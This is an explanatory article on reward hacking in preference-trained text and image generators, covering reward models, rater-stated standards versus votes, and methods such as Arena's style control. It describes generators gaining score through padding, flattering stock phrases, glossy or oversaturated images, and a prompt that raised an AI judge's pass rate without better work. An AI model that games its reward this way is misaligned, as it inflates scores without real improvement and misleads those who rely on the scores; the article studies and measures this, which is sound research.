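# Features that raters disown but reward, as evidence of reward hacking in matters of taste

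## What it means for raters to disown a feature they reward

A disowned feature is a property of an AI system's outputs that raters say should not count when they compare them, such as the length of an answer or the saturation of a picture. Raters are people, or AI models standing in for them, who say which of two outputs is better. Developers use these choices to train systems that write and draw. Raters sometimes favour a property that they would reject as a reason for their choice if asked. A system can then be chosen more often by producing more of that property, so it is unclear whether the system has improved or has only learned to exploit the way raters score it.

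The problem is hardest in matters of taste, because nobody can look up which of two watercolours is better the way they can check a sum or run a program.

### From votes to a reward

Training of this kind starts with pairs. A rater sees a prompt (the user's request) and two outputs, and picks one. The vote records which output won and gives no reasons. Developers then fit a reward model, a model that learns from many such votes to give any single output a score. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write in this form:

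$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of output $A$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The scores are on the logit scale, so the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that one output beats the other. Outputs with equal scores each win 50% of the time, and an output that leads by 0.24 wins about 56% of the time, since $1/(1+e^{-0.24}) \approx 0.56$. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

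Vote collections can be very large. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model to about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. The votes came from Arena, a company that ranks AI models by having users choose between outputs without knowing which model produced them.

Developers next train the generator, the system that produces the text or images, to earn higher scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective:

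$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator, which the literature calls a policy, and $y$ is an output drawn from it. The second term measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In the main experiments of Ban and colleagues, the generator drew 24 images for each prompt, and each update pushed it towards the images that scored well within that group and away from those that scored badly. The objective does not distinguish between scores due to quality and scores due to length or brightness.

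### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the designers wanted the score to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy earns under two different reward functions, say the proxy used in training and the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

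$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values all three rooms equally. If the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 but has a true value of 2, while cleaning only the attic earns 1 and has a true value of 1. Switching the robot to the attic therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true value. If the proxy reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, no switch between sets of rooms has this effect.

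Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable under this definition only if one of the two is constant. Almost any learned reward is therefore hackable in principle, so knowing that a reward is hackable tells us little about a particular training run. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead defined hackability relative to a base policy. Under their definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. For a generator, the natural base policy is the model before training.

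### Why taste is a hard case

Both definitions presuppose a true reward. The robot's owner can measure it by counting clean rooms. For most other tasks, "True reward is an idealization", as Wahi (2026) writes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, and researchers have to rely on some independent measurement. Sometimes a good one exists. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, which showed that the higher pass rate did not reflect better work.

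A preference for one picture over another has no separate measure to check it against. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues), from the image developer Krea, notes that developers can check an image against the user's stated intent to see whether it follows the prompt, whereas general aesthetic rewards are "inherently subjective". Raters also disagree with one another. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates between annotators of 65.7% and 59.7% for two widely used collections of image preferences, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

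Image researchers mostly rely on human judgement to decide whether a reward has been hacked. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, say that reward hacking occurs when scores increase while humans judge the images to be worse. This test works when the judges come to dislike the result. Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2 [dev] on a preference reward alone, and the score kept rising while quality levelled off and then fell. When the reward came from their own model, even the best version from that run won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator according to one AI judge, and 41.7% according to another.

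But suppose the raters keep voting for the trained generator, partly because its pictures are glossier. New votes for it then rise along with the reward, and if those votes are the true reward, neither formal definition classifies this as reward hacking. The raters' own statement that gloss should not have counted is one of the few remaining pieces of evidence that something has gone wrong.

### Five features

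Two of the most often named features, length and stock phrasing, are features of text. Length is the best known. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare a ten-word answer on the benefits of exercise (better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles, less stress) with a 41-word version that has much the same content but is padded with expressions like "muscular fortification". Stock phrasing is ready-made wording that would fit almost any question. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example, which they classify as sycophancy, of an answer that opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

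The other three apply to images. Saturation is the intensity of colour, as in a lawn greener than real grass. Contrast is the difference between light and dark, as in a portrait with one cheek in solid black and the other in glaring white. Gloss is a sheen over the whole image. A blog post, *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), describes AI images as generally shiny and bright, with waxy skin, and Shen and colleagues noticed "excessive glossiness" in the output of a generator they compared with their own.

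Any of these features can also be what the user wanted. A carnival poster needs strong colour, and a request for a full explanation needs length. Lee and colleagues make the same point about blur, which a photographer may have chosen but automatic quality filters may treat as a defect. Ban and colleagues apply this distinction in training. They count a drift towards photorealism as an exploit when the prompt specifies a cartoon, but not when it asks for a photograph. Raters therefore disown a feature only for a given kind of comparison, and a list of disowned features has to include the kind of comparison each one applies to.

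### The test as an argument

For a feature F and a given kind of comparison, the proposed test runs as follows.

1. Raters say that F should not count.
2. F by itself raises the reward.
3. Training increased F.
4. Part of the measured gain came from F.
5. Therefore, that part of the gain is an exploit.

The words "by itself" in premise 2 matter because longer answers often contain more facts, and a reward model that gives them higher scores may be responding to the facts. To separate the two, researchers need matched pairs of outputs that differ in F and in as little else as possible. These are hard to make. The padded answer about exercise, for example, also mentions a minimum of thirty minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, so a reader may prefer it for those details rather than for its length.

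Premise 3 needs its own evidence because a generator may not exploit a weakness in its reward. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes two image-inpainting models, which fill in missing parts of a picture, trained on the same reward model, HPSv2. BrushNet produced "unnaturally vivid colors", while FLUX.1 Fill produced pleasing results.

Nor does premise 4 follow from premises 2 and 3. Write $y$ for an output of the trained generator and $y_F$ for the same output with F put back to its level before training. The part of the gain that came from F is then

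$$G_F = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_F)\big].$$

Suppose the reward rises with saturation in dull pictures but is flat in colourful ones, and training made colourful pictures more colourful. Then $G_F$ is close to zero, even though saturation raises the reward in dull pictures and training increased saturation.

The conclusion is weaker than a finding of reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, which involves a fall in true reward. A writing model can become more accurate and more long-winded in the same training run, and so end up better overall even though part of its measured gain reflects no improvement in quality. Wahi allows for such cases, noting that an exploit can raise the proxy without changing task quality.

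The argument's main crux is a further assumption that the raters' stated standard, rather than their votes, determines what the reward ought to measure. Someone who thinks that votes reveal taste, and that statements about taste are mostly politeness, can accept all four premises and deny the conclusion.

### Two gaps that look like one

When a reward model gives high scores to a feature that raters disown, there are two places where the discrepancy can arise, and writers often run them together. Let $s$ be the weight that raters say F should have, $h$ the weight that a statistical model estimates from their choices, and $m$ the weight that F has in the reward model's scores. Then

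$$m - s = (h - s) + (m - h).$$

The rater gap, $h - s$, is how far people depart from their own standard. The model gap, $m - h$, is how much more heavily the reward model weights F than the people whose votes trained it. For a feature that raters disown outright, $s$ is zero.

An experiment on faces illustrates the rater gap, although facial attractiveness is not one of the five features. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 participants rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated. Half were real photographs, and the analysis compared only those, so differences in rendering could not explain the result. Participants told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" still tended to place the face they found more attractive higher (p = 0.0018). The tendency was stronger when the instruction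 was to rank by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028 for the difference). However, the standard that attractiveness should be irrelevant came from the researchers, not from anything the participants declared.

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide evidence for the model gap. They built matched pairs for five features of text (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (r = −0.12) but positively with reward model choices (r = +0.36). People in this data mildly disfavoured the features, so their choices don't explain why reward models favoured them. The gap varied by feature, and for list formatting the reward model choices were much closer to the human ones.

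Image reward models offer similar evidence. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2 is biased towards reddish tones, PickScore towards purple images and ImageReward towards overexposed ones. All three learned from human comparisons, but a shared human weakness for colour probably wouldn't produce three different biases. Some of the variation may still reflect human preferences, because the models learned from different raters and different pictures.

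The evidence that can reveal the exploit depends on the type of gap. If the whole discrepancy is a model gap, fresh votes will expose it because the reward rises but the votes do not improve, and the remedy is a better reward model. If it is a rater gap, fresh votes will confirm the gain, and a reward model that reproduces the raters' votes perfectly will also reproduce their lapse. Developers would then have to change what they ask raters to do or overrule some of the votes.

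### Claims about influence and claims about standards

A hastily written questionnaire may not distinguish "I did not look at length" from "length should not matter." The first is a claim about what influenced a choice, and the rater's own choices can show it to be false. How often such claims are accurate is an empirical question. The second is a claim about standards, which choices cannot refute because a person can hold a standard and fail to meet it.

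Premise 1 needs a claim about raters' standards, meaning what they think ought to influence their votes. A rater might say that length played no part in her votes when they lean steadily towards longer answers. She has misdescribed her votes but has not disowned length. Shown the pattern, she might reply that the longer answers were more thorough and that she would choose them again. Another rater might admit that bright colours win him over and add that they ought not to, in which case he has disowned the feature while describing his votes accurately.

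A standard written into a rater's instructions is not evidence of what the rater would say unprompted. For example, Ban and colleagues compared images using an AI judge whose prompt included the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", but the prompt's designers set that standard. Shen and colleagues asked annotators whether any of three images showed hacking artefacts "such as being too saturated, too smooth, or lacking image details". This wording tells people in advance that heavy saturation is a fault. It also concerns excess, and a rater who calls a picture too saturated may well think that saturation should count and that this picture has the wrong amount.

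### Which step tests which premise

The procedure takes the premises roughly in order. A negative answer at each step has a different meaning.

| Step | Question | What it tests | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the disowned features | Do raters hold that F should not count in this kind of comparison? | Premise 1 | F may be part of the taste that training ought to serve |
| Measure choices and scores | Does F by itself win votes, and does it raise the reward model's score? | Premise 2, and the size of each gap | Any rise in F is a side effect of something else |
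| Examine the raters' statements | Are the statements reliable, and should they outrank the votes? | Premise 1, and the assumption behind the conclusion | The premises may hold without making the gain an exploit |
| Follow F through training | Did F increase? | Premise 3 | The reward has a weakness that training left alone |
| Put F back to its earlier level | Does part of the gain disappear? | Premise 4 | The gain came from elsewhere |
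| Reach a verdict | Do the premises hold together, for the same F and the same kind of comparison? | The conclusion | The case for an exploit remains unproven |

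## Drawing up the list of features that should not count

The argument's first premise requires a list of features, with evidence for each that raters think it should not count in a given kind of comparison. Researchers have to collect candidate features before they ask raters about them, since a rater can hardly reject a feature she has not noticed. They then have to ask, because a feature that looks superficial to a researcher may be what raters want.

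### Finding candidates

The instructions that developers write for raters are an easy place to start. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes comparisons of chatbot answers that Nvidia collected from paid raters. The raters had to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They also had to penalise unnecessary verbosity and pick the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied. Because better formatting was a legitimate reason to prefer an answer, these instructions don't justify putting formatting on a list of disowned features.

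Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a different rule on length in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later collection of more than 40,000 comparisons. They told annotators that succinctness or verbosity should in most cases have "no direct impact" on the ranking. Irrelevant detail counted as a fault of clarity, and missing information as a fault of completeness. The newer rule thus disowns length itself, giving it a stated weight of about zero, whereas the older rule gave padding a negative weight.

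The design of a dataset can also point to candidates. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. They instructed the models to keep each reply within 50 words, partly so that length would not distort the ratings.

All of this covers only the faults that developers foresaw and disowned. Researchers can find others by comparing a generator's outputs before and after training, for instance by counting which words became more common. They can also use methods that search a collection of votes and describe in words what the winning outputs have in common.

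Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for a short list of written principles, a "constitution", that lets a language model reproduce the raters' choices:

$$\arg\max_{c}\; \mathrm{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the raters' choices, $p_M(c)$ for the choices that language model $M$ makes when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ for the largest number of principles allowed. The algorithm has five steps:

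1. A language model reads each pair, with the winner marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. The algorithm groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model works out which output each principle would favour in each pair.
5. The algorithm keeps the principles that agree with the raters more often than they disagree.

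Findeis and colleagues generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that might indicate a bias, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. One principle was to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched the raters' choice in 57.7% of the PRISM pairs to which it applied, and in 57.1% of those from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. Guessing would match 50%. A principle favouring numbered lists matched more often, at 71.6% and 62.3%, but applied to far fewer pairs.

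The language model treated the length principle as relevant to about 97% of pairs in both datasets, even though PRISM's replies were meant to be 50 words at most. Overly long answers cannot have appeared in nearly every pair, so the model probably applied the principle as "pick the longer one". Preferring the longer of two short replies does not show a taste for padding. Findeis and colleagues also warn that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that raters may never have used them.

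A statistical alternative comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-expresses the difference in terms of 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. A language model studies five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description of it. Another model tries the description out on 300 further pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions fail. Finally, they fit a regression for each remaining feature:

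$$P(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here $y=1$ means the first answer won, $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ the first answer has than the second, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the feature's estimated weight with length held constant.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with an objectively correct answer. These are some of the effects they found:

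| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in predicted win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena under its later name) | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
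| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

On average, the features recovered 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance, so they miss much of what influences votes. The method also can't identify length as a disowned feature, because the regression holds length constant, so length has to be added to the list by other means. Nor can it detect a feature that doesn't differ between the two outputs being compared. For example, if every picture in a collection is glossy, the votes can't show whether raters prefer gloss.

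Some of these effects look like weaknesses that training could exploit. Movva and colleagues flag the penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF because a model could learn from it to sound sure of everything. By contrast, the penalty for sustainability probably doesn't reflect hostility to the topic, since three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Annotators might still say that it should count when someone asks about the environment, and a regression on their votes can't show whether they would.

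### Three ways to ask

Researchers can ask raters to explain their choices, to rate how much a feature should matter in general, or to judge a single difference between two outputs. Suitable wording for length might look like this:

| Format | Sample wording | An answer that disowns length |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason | "Which answer is better, and why? Did they differ in any way that you think a judge should ignore?" | "B is longer, but that shouldn't matter." |
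| Importance rating | "When you compare two answers to a request for advice, how much should length count, apart from the information in them?" (−100: longer should count against; 0: should not count; 100: longer should count in favour) | A rating close to 0 |
| Direct question on a matched pair | "The user asked for a quick tip. Both answers give the same tip, but B is longer. Should that difference count here?" (Yes, for A; yes, for B; no; no view) | "No" |

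All three use "should" because "Did length affect your choice?" would get raters to report what influenced them, rather than what ought to. They also let a rater say that length should count against an answer, which is different from saying it should be ignored. A yes-or-no question would not distinguish these two views.

### What raters write when they explain a choice

Annotators' written reasons can correct a wrong guess about why they preferred a reply. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from the HelpSteer2 data in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely admit confusion. The annotator preferred the longer one for its tone, because the other seemed "a little snarky" and its request that the user rephrase in English seemed dismissive. An outsider might have attributed the preference to the longer reply's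 extra detail.

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had a language model read the annotators' justifications and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the comparison discussed how friendly the responses were. The model found stylistic factors in 5.9% of justifications and sycophantic ones in 1.4%. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked.

The two categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Stylistic" covers ten qualities of tone, such as friendliness, humour and persuasiveness, the most frequent of which was "engaging" (2.7%). "Sycophantic" covers matching the user's writing style (1.0%) and agreeing with the user's stated or implied views (0.3% and 0.03%). Length and layout belong to other categories. The same language model classified 23.6% of justifications as discussing verbosity and 13.5% as discussing structure. In the annotators'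 guidelines, an example justification comparing two answers about photosynthesis includes the words "the style and formatting of the better response is preferred".

The HelpSteer3 justifications are even weaker evidence that raters reject length. Wang and colleagues searched them for words such as "concise", "detailed", "thorough" and "verbose", and found at least one in 31.2%. The share was 38.0% for programming tasks and 21.7% for tasks in languages other than English. Annotators thus kept citing something close to length after reading that it should rarely matter. Many may still have followed the rule, since "detailed" can refer to content, "verbose" can be a complaint about irrelevant material, and the rule allowed length to break ties. But raters who cite a feature this often have not disowned it outright. Padding that adds no information is a better candidate for the list than length.

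Such counts are also unreliable. For HelpSteer2, the 2024 analysis found verbosity words in 4.0% of justifications, while the 2025 analysis found words from the same list in 46.5%. The later analysis seems to have counted all the justifications instead of one per comparison, but that could hardly explain an elevenfold difference. A researcher who saw only the lower figure might conclude that annotators barely thought about length.

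More importantly, a rater's silence about a feature doesn't show that she rejects it as a reason. A rater who never mentions gloss may not have noticed it, may have noticed it and set it aside, may have been swayed by it but thought it an improper reason to give, or may have had no room left. HelpSteer3 asked for one or two sentences, and its justifications average 215 characters, against 483 in HelpSteer2. That difference in length alone reduces how often any factor comes up. Instructions that rank the proper reasons also discourage people from writing down improper ones. The 5.9% and 1.4% therefore cannot show that annotators reject a friendly tone or flattery as grounds for a choice.

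Some researchers do draw conclusions from what people leave out. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* uses a mushroom-foraging task in which the reward depends on colour, shape and weight. If a user prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, the paper infers that they may not care about its weight. That is sensible with three known features, but less so with two pictures, which can differ in more ways than anyone would list. Even a correct inference would show only that the user is indifferent to a feature, not that they disown it.

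### What raters say matters in general

PRISM has importance ratings from before and after people used the models. Before any conversation, Kirk and colleagues showed participants statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Participants answered on a slider from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", which recorded a score from 0 to 100 that they did not see.

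Average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Raters therefore openly endorse good writing, and including polish in general on the list would contradict them. Participants disagreed far more about whether a model should reflect the user's own values, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. If those ratings had been normally distributed, about 44% of participants would have been below the midpoint, so a middling average can result from large groups with opposite standards.

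Even the lowest possible ratings on these sliders could not have shown that anyone disowned a feature, because someone who disagrees that creativity is important might want judges to disregard it or might be happy for it to break a tie. The sliders also left out length and formatting.

After each conversation, participants rated statements about what had influenced their choice, such as "I chose this response because it was well-written". These ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had said was important beforehand. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Except on safety, the ratings correlated strongly with ratings of how well the chosen model had performed. Participants who thought a reply was well written tended to say they chose it for that reason, so the questions about reasons and quality may have measured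 much the same thing.

People raise different concerns when asked about AI behaviour in the abstract than when asked to compare two answers. Bell and colleagues compared the written reasons in HelpSteer2 with descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that PRISM participants wrote before their conversations. The HelpSteer2 reasons focused on whether an answer was direct and correct, while the PRISM descriptions mentioned tone, fairness and safety much more often. The people and tasks also differed, so the contrast cannot be attributed entirely to the format of the question. One plausible cause, according to Bell and colleagues, is that annotators have little reason to mention a fault that current models rarely show. A list based only on reactions to today's outputs could therefore miss a feature that later training makes excessive.

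### Asking about one difference at a time

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested a way of asking people about specific features of a specific pair. In two experiments, with 450 and 449 participants, people made 20 choices between moral actions or between films. After each choice, one group saw three preferences that a statistical model had inferred from it, such as a liking for emotional depth, and affirmed or removed each one. Another group could regrade the preferences on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The model then used the corrections to predict further choices.

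For moral dilemmas, affirming and removing preferences improved the accuracy of those predictions by 4.5 percentage points, and regrading improved it by 2.3. For films, regrading improved accuracy by 2.6 points, but affirming and removing made no reliable difference (−0.7). Participants who had affirmed or removed film preferences still clearly preferred the summary of their taste that included their corrections to one that didn't. People can endorse a description of their preferences that doesn't help predict their choices, so their agreement with a ready-made description is weak evidence.

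The experiment asked people what they liked. To produce a list of disowned features, it would have to ask them whether the difference ought to count. The question should have no preselected answer, because a rater who clicks through quickly will leave it in place.

A rater asked whether gloss should count may say no because the question makes gloss sound trivial. Control questions help to detect this. A few pairs can differ in something that clearly should count, such as a factual error, and a few in something that clearly should not, such as which answer appears second. If raters say that a factual error should not count either, their rejection of gloss is weak evidence of what they value. Position is a realistic control because it may affect votes. In HelpSteer2, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%, although Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may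 have produced more of the second responses.

Raters may also have no standard to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews six decades of evidence that people answer survey questions on which they hold no opinion, and that the pattern of answers changes sharply when "I don't know" is an option. The direct question therefore offers "no view". The paper also recommends checking whether people give the same answer when a question is asked again later, with different wording or in a different order. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data on harmful content flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The share of raters who disown a feature could be just as sensitive to which raters are included, so researchers should report it with and without the inconsistent ones.

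Raters can each use a word consistently and still mean different things by it. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive. Similarly, "glossy" could suggest wet highlights to one person and smooth skin to another. Showing raters a matched pair along with the word reduces this problem, because they can see which difference is meant.

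### When to ask, whom to ask and about which request

Raters are best asked about their standards after all the votes are in. A rater who has just said that length should not matter will probably watch for it, so her votes will no longer show how she chooses when nobody has mentioned length. Asking her about a pair right after she votes on it encourages her to defend her choice. Waiting until the voting is over and asking about pairs she has not voted on avoids both problems.

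The people who answer should come from the group whose votes trained the reward model, because the rater gap, $h - s$, compares votes with the voters' own standard. If $h$ comes from crowd workers and $s$ from professional photographers, the difference may only show that the two groups have different taste. Groups do differ in taste. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Experts are still useful for suggesting candidates and for noticing padding that a layperson would take for information. They are also the right people to ask when they cast the votes, as in HelpSteer3, which used annotators with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering experience for code. When a product serves the general public, it is also reasonable to ask its users, but as a separate group with a separate result.

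Each question also has to include the request, since gloss may suit an advertising photograph but spoil a documentary one. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators rated verbosity against what the prompt called for, so a "yes" followed by an explanation could be verbose for a yes-or-no question. Researchers can ask raters about the same difference in gloss under several kinds of request, and list gloss only for the kinds where raters reject it. Any automatic detector they use later will also need the request as input.

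None of the datasets discussed above contains pictures, so researchers would have to collect new answers about saturation, contrast and gloss. Until they do, the claim that raters disown these features rests on little more than the impressions of people who build image models.

### How many raters must agree

There is no fixed share of raters who must disown a feature before it counts as disowned. A bare majority is a poor threshold, because almost half of the raters might still regard the supposed exploit as an improvement. Two thirds is a more defensible minimum, provided that raters with "no view" stay in the total. The estimated share is also less certain when the sample is small. If 33 of 50 raters say that a difference should not count, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 78%, which barely excludes an even split. With the same share among 200 raters, it runs from roughly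 59% to 72%.

How the remaining raters answer also matters. Suppose 66% say that gloss should not count in portraits. If the other 34% want it to count against a picture, a reward that favours gloss goes against everyone's standard. If they want it to count in a picture's favour, the same reward matches the standard of a sizeable minority. Such minorities exist. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators preferred paragraphs, although the annotators as a whole strongly preferred bullet points.

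Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by comparing each rater's votes with that rater's own stated standards. For example, they can look only at the portrait votes of raters who say gloss should not count in portraits. If those raters still tend to favour glossy portraits, their votes conflict with their own standard, however many other people share it. This comparison requires datasets that link every vote to an anonymous rater, as PRISM does, and enough votes from each rater to estimate how much weight they give to gloss.

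## Measuring whether raters reward the feature anyway

Once researchers have a list of disowned features, they can estimate $h$, the weight of each one in raters' choices. They can fit a regression to existing votes, with the feature as an explanatory variable, or run an experiment in which people choose between the two items in a matched pair. A regression costs little and draws on real use, but it cannot separate a liking for the feature from a liking for whatever tends to come with it. An experiment can if the pairs are well matched, though it takes more judgements than one might expect.

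### Style as a variable in Arena's ranking

In 2024, users of Chatbot Arena wondered why OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The research group that then ran the site offered an answer in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The ordinary ranking gives each model a single strength, $\beta$, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. LMSYS added a term for the appearance of the two answers, a method it calls style control:

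$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

The four $z$ terms are differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each coefficient $\gamma$ is the estimated weight of one feature. For a feature that answer A has in amount $f_A$ and answer B in amount $f_B$, the difference is

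$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right).$$

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it relative. Before normalising, a 20-token difference gets a value of 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20.

LMSYS fitted the model with different sets of controls:

| Controls in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
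|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising means measuring in standard deviations, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of votes when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same. A lead of one standard deviation in lists raises an answer's share of votes by less than one percentage point.

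These weights were large enough to reorder the ranking. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Claude 3 Opus seems to have lost more votes because of its plain formatting than because of its short answers, since controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th and controlling for length alone moved it only to 14th.

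The length coefficient has been steady since. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji counts and the tone of each answer to the regression, and the coefficient for length was 0.238. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't account for which models wrote the answers, and recent models tend to be both more expressive and more capable. With the other variables in the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029. Later that year LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations and described the style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time.

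Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled version as the default for text. For search, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the ranking without style control the default again in August 2025, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added variables for two other influences on votes, which it had found in comparisons inserted into ordinary chats: an advantage for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

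Arena has no style-controlled ranking of image generators, so it reports no weight for saturation or gloss. For text, LMArena has released the code that fits the model, so researchers can add their own features, such as a count of stock phrases.

Voters elsewhere also favour longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes comparisons that people made during their own conversations on the company's chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw win rates partly reflect which models write long answers, but voters still leaned towards longer and more heavily formatted answers when Scale AI held the models constant in a regression.

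### Why the length coefficient does not measure padding

The previous step suggested that raters disown padding more clearly than they disown length. Neither regression includes a measure of how much information an answer contains, so they don't show how much of the preference for length is a preference for padding.

Suppose voters give length itself a weight of $\gamma$ and information a weight of $\delta$, and that an answer one standard deviation longer contains on average $\kappa$ more units of information. A regression that leaves information out will then estimate roughly

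$$\hat\gamma \approx \gamma + \delta\kappa.$$

This is the standard formula for omitted-variable bias, which is exact in linear regression and approximate here. If $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 0$, voters like padding and the estimate is 0.25. If $\gamma = 0$ and both $\delta$ and $\kappa$ are 0.5, voters are indifferent to padding and reward only information, but the estimate is still 0.25. Collecting more votes will not distinguish these cases, because the relation between length and winning is the same in both.

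LMSYS's coefficients include an example of this bias. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when the regression left out length and 0.031 when it included length. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the coefficient of 0.111 partly reflected the effect of length. The coefficient for length may likewise partly reflect the effect of information.

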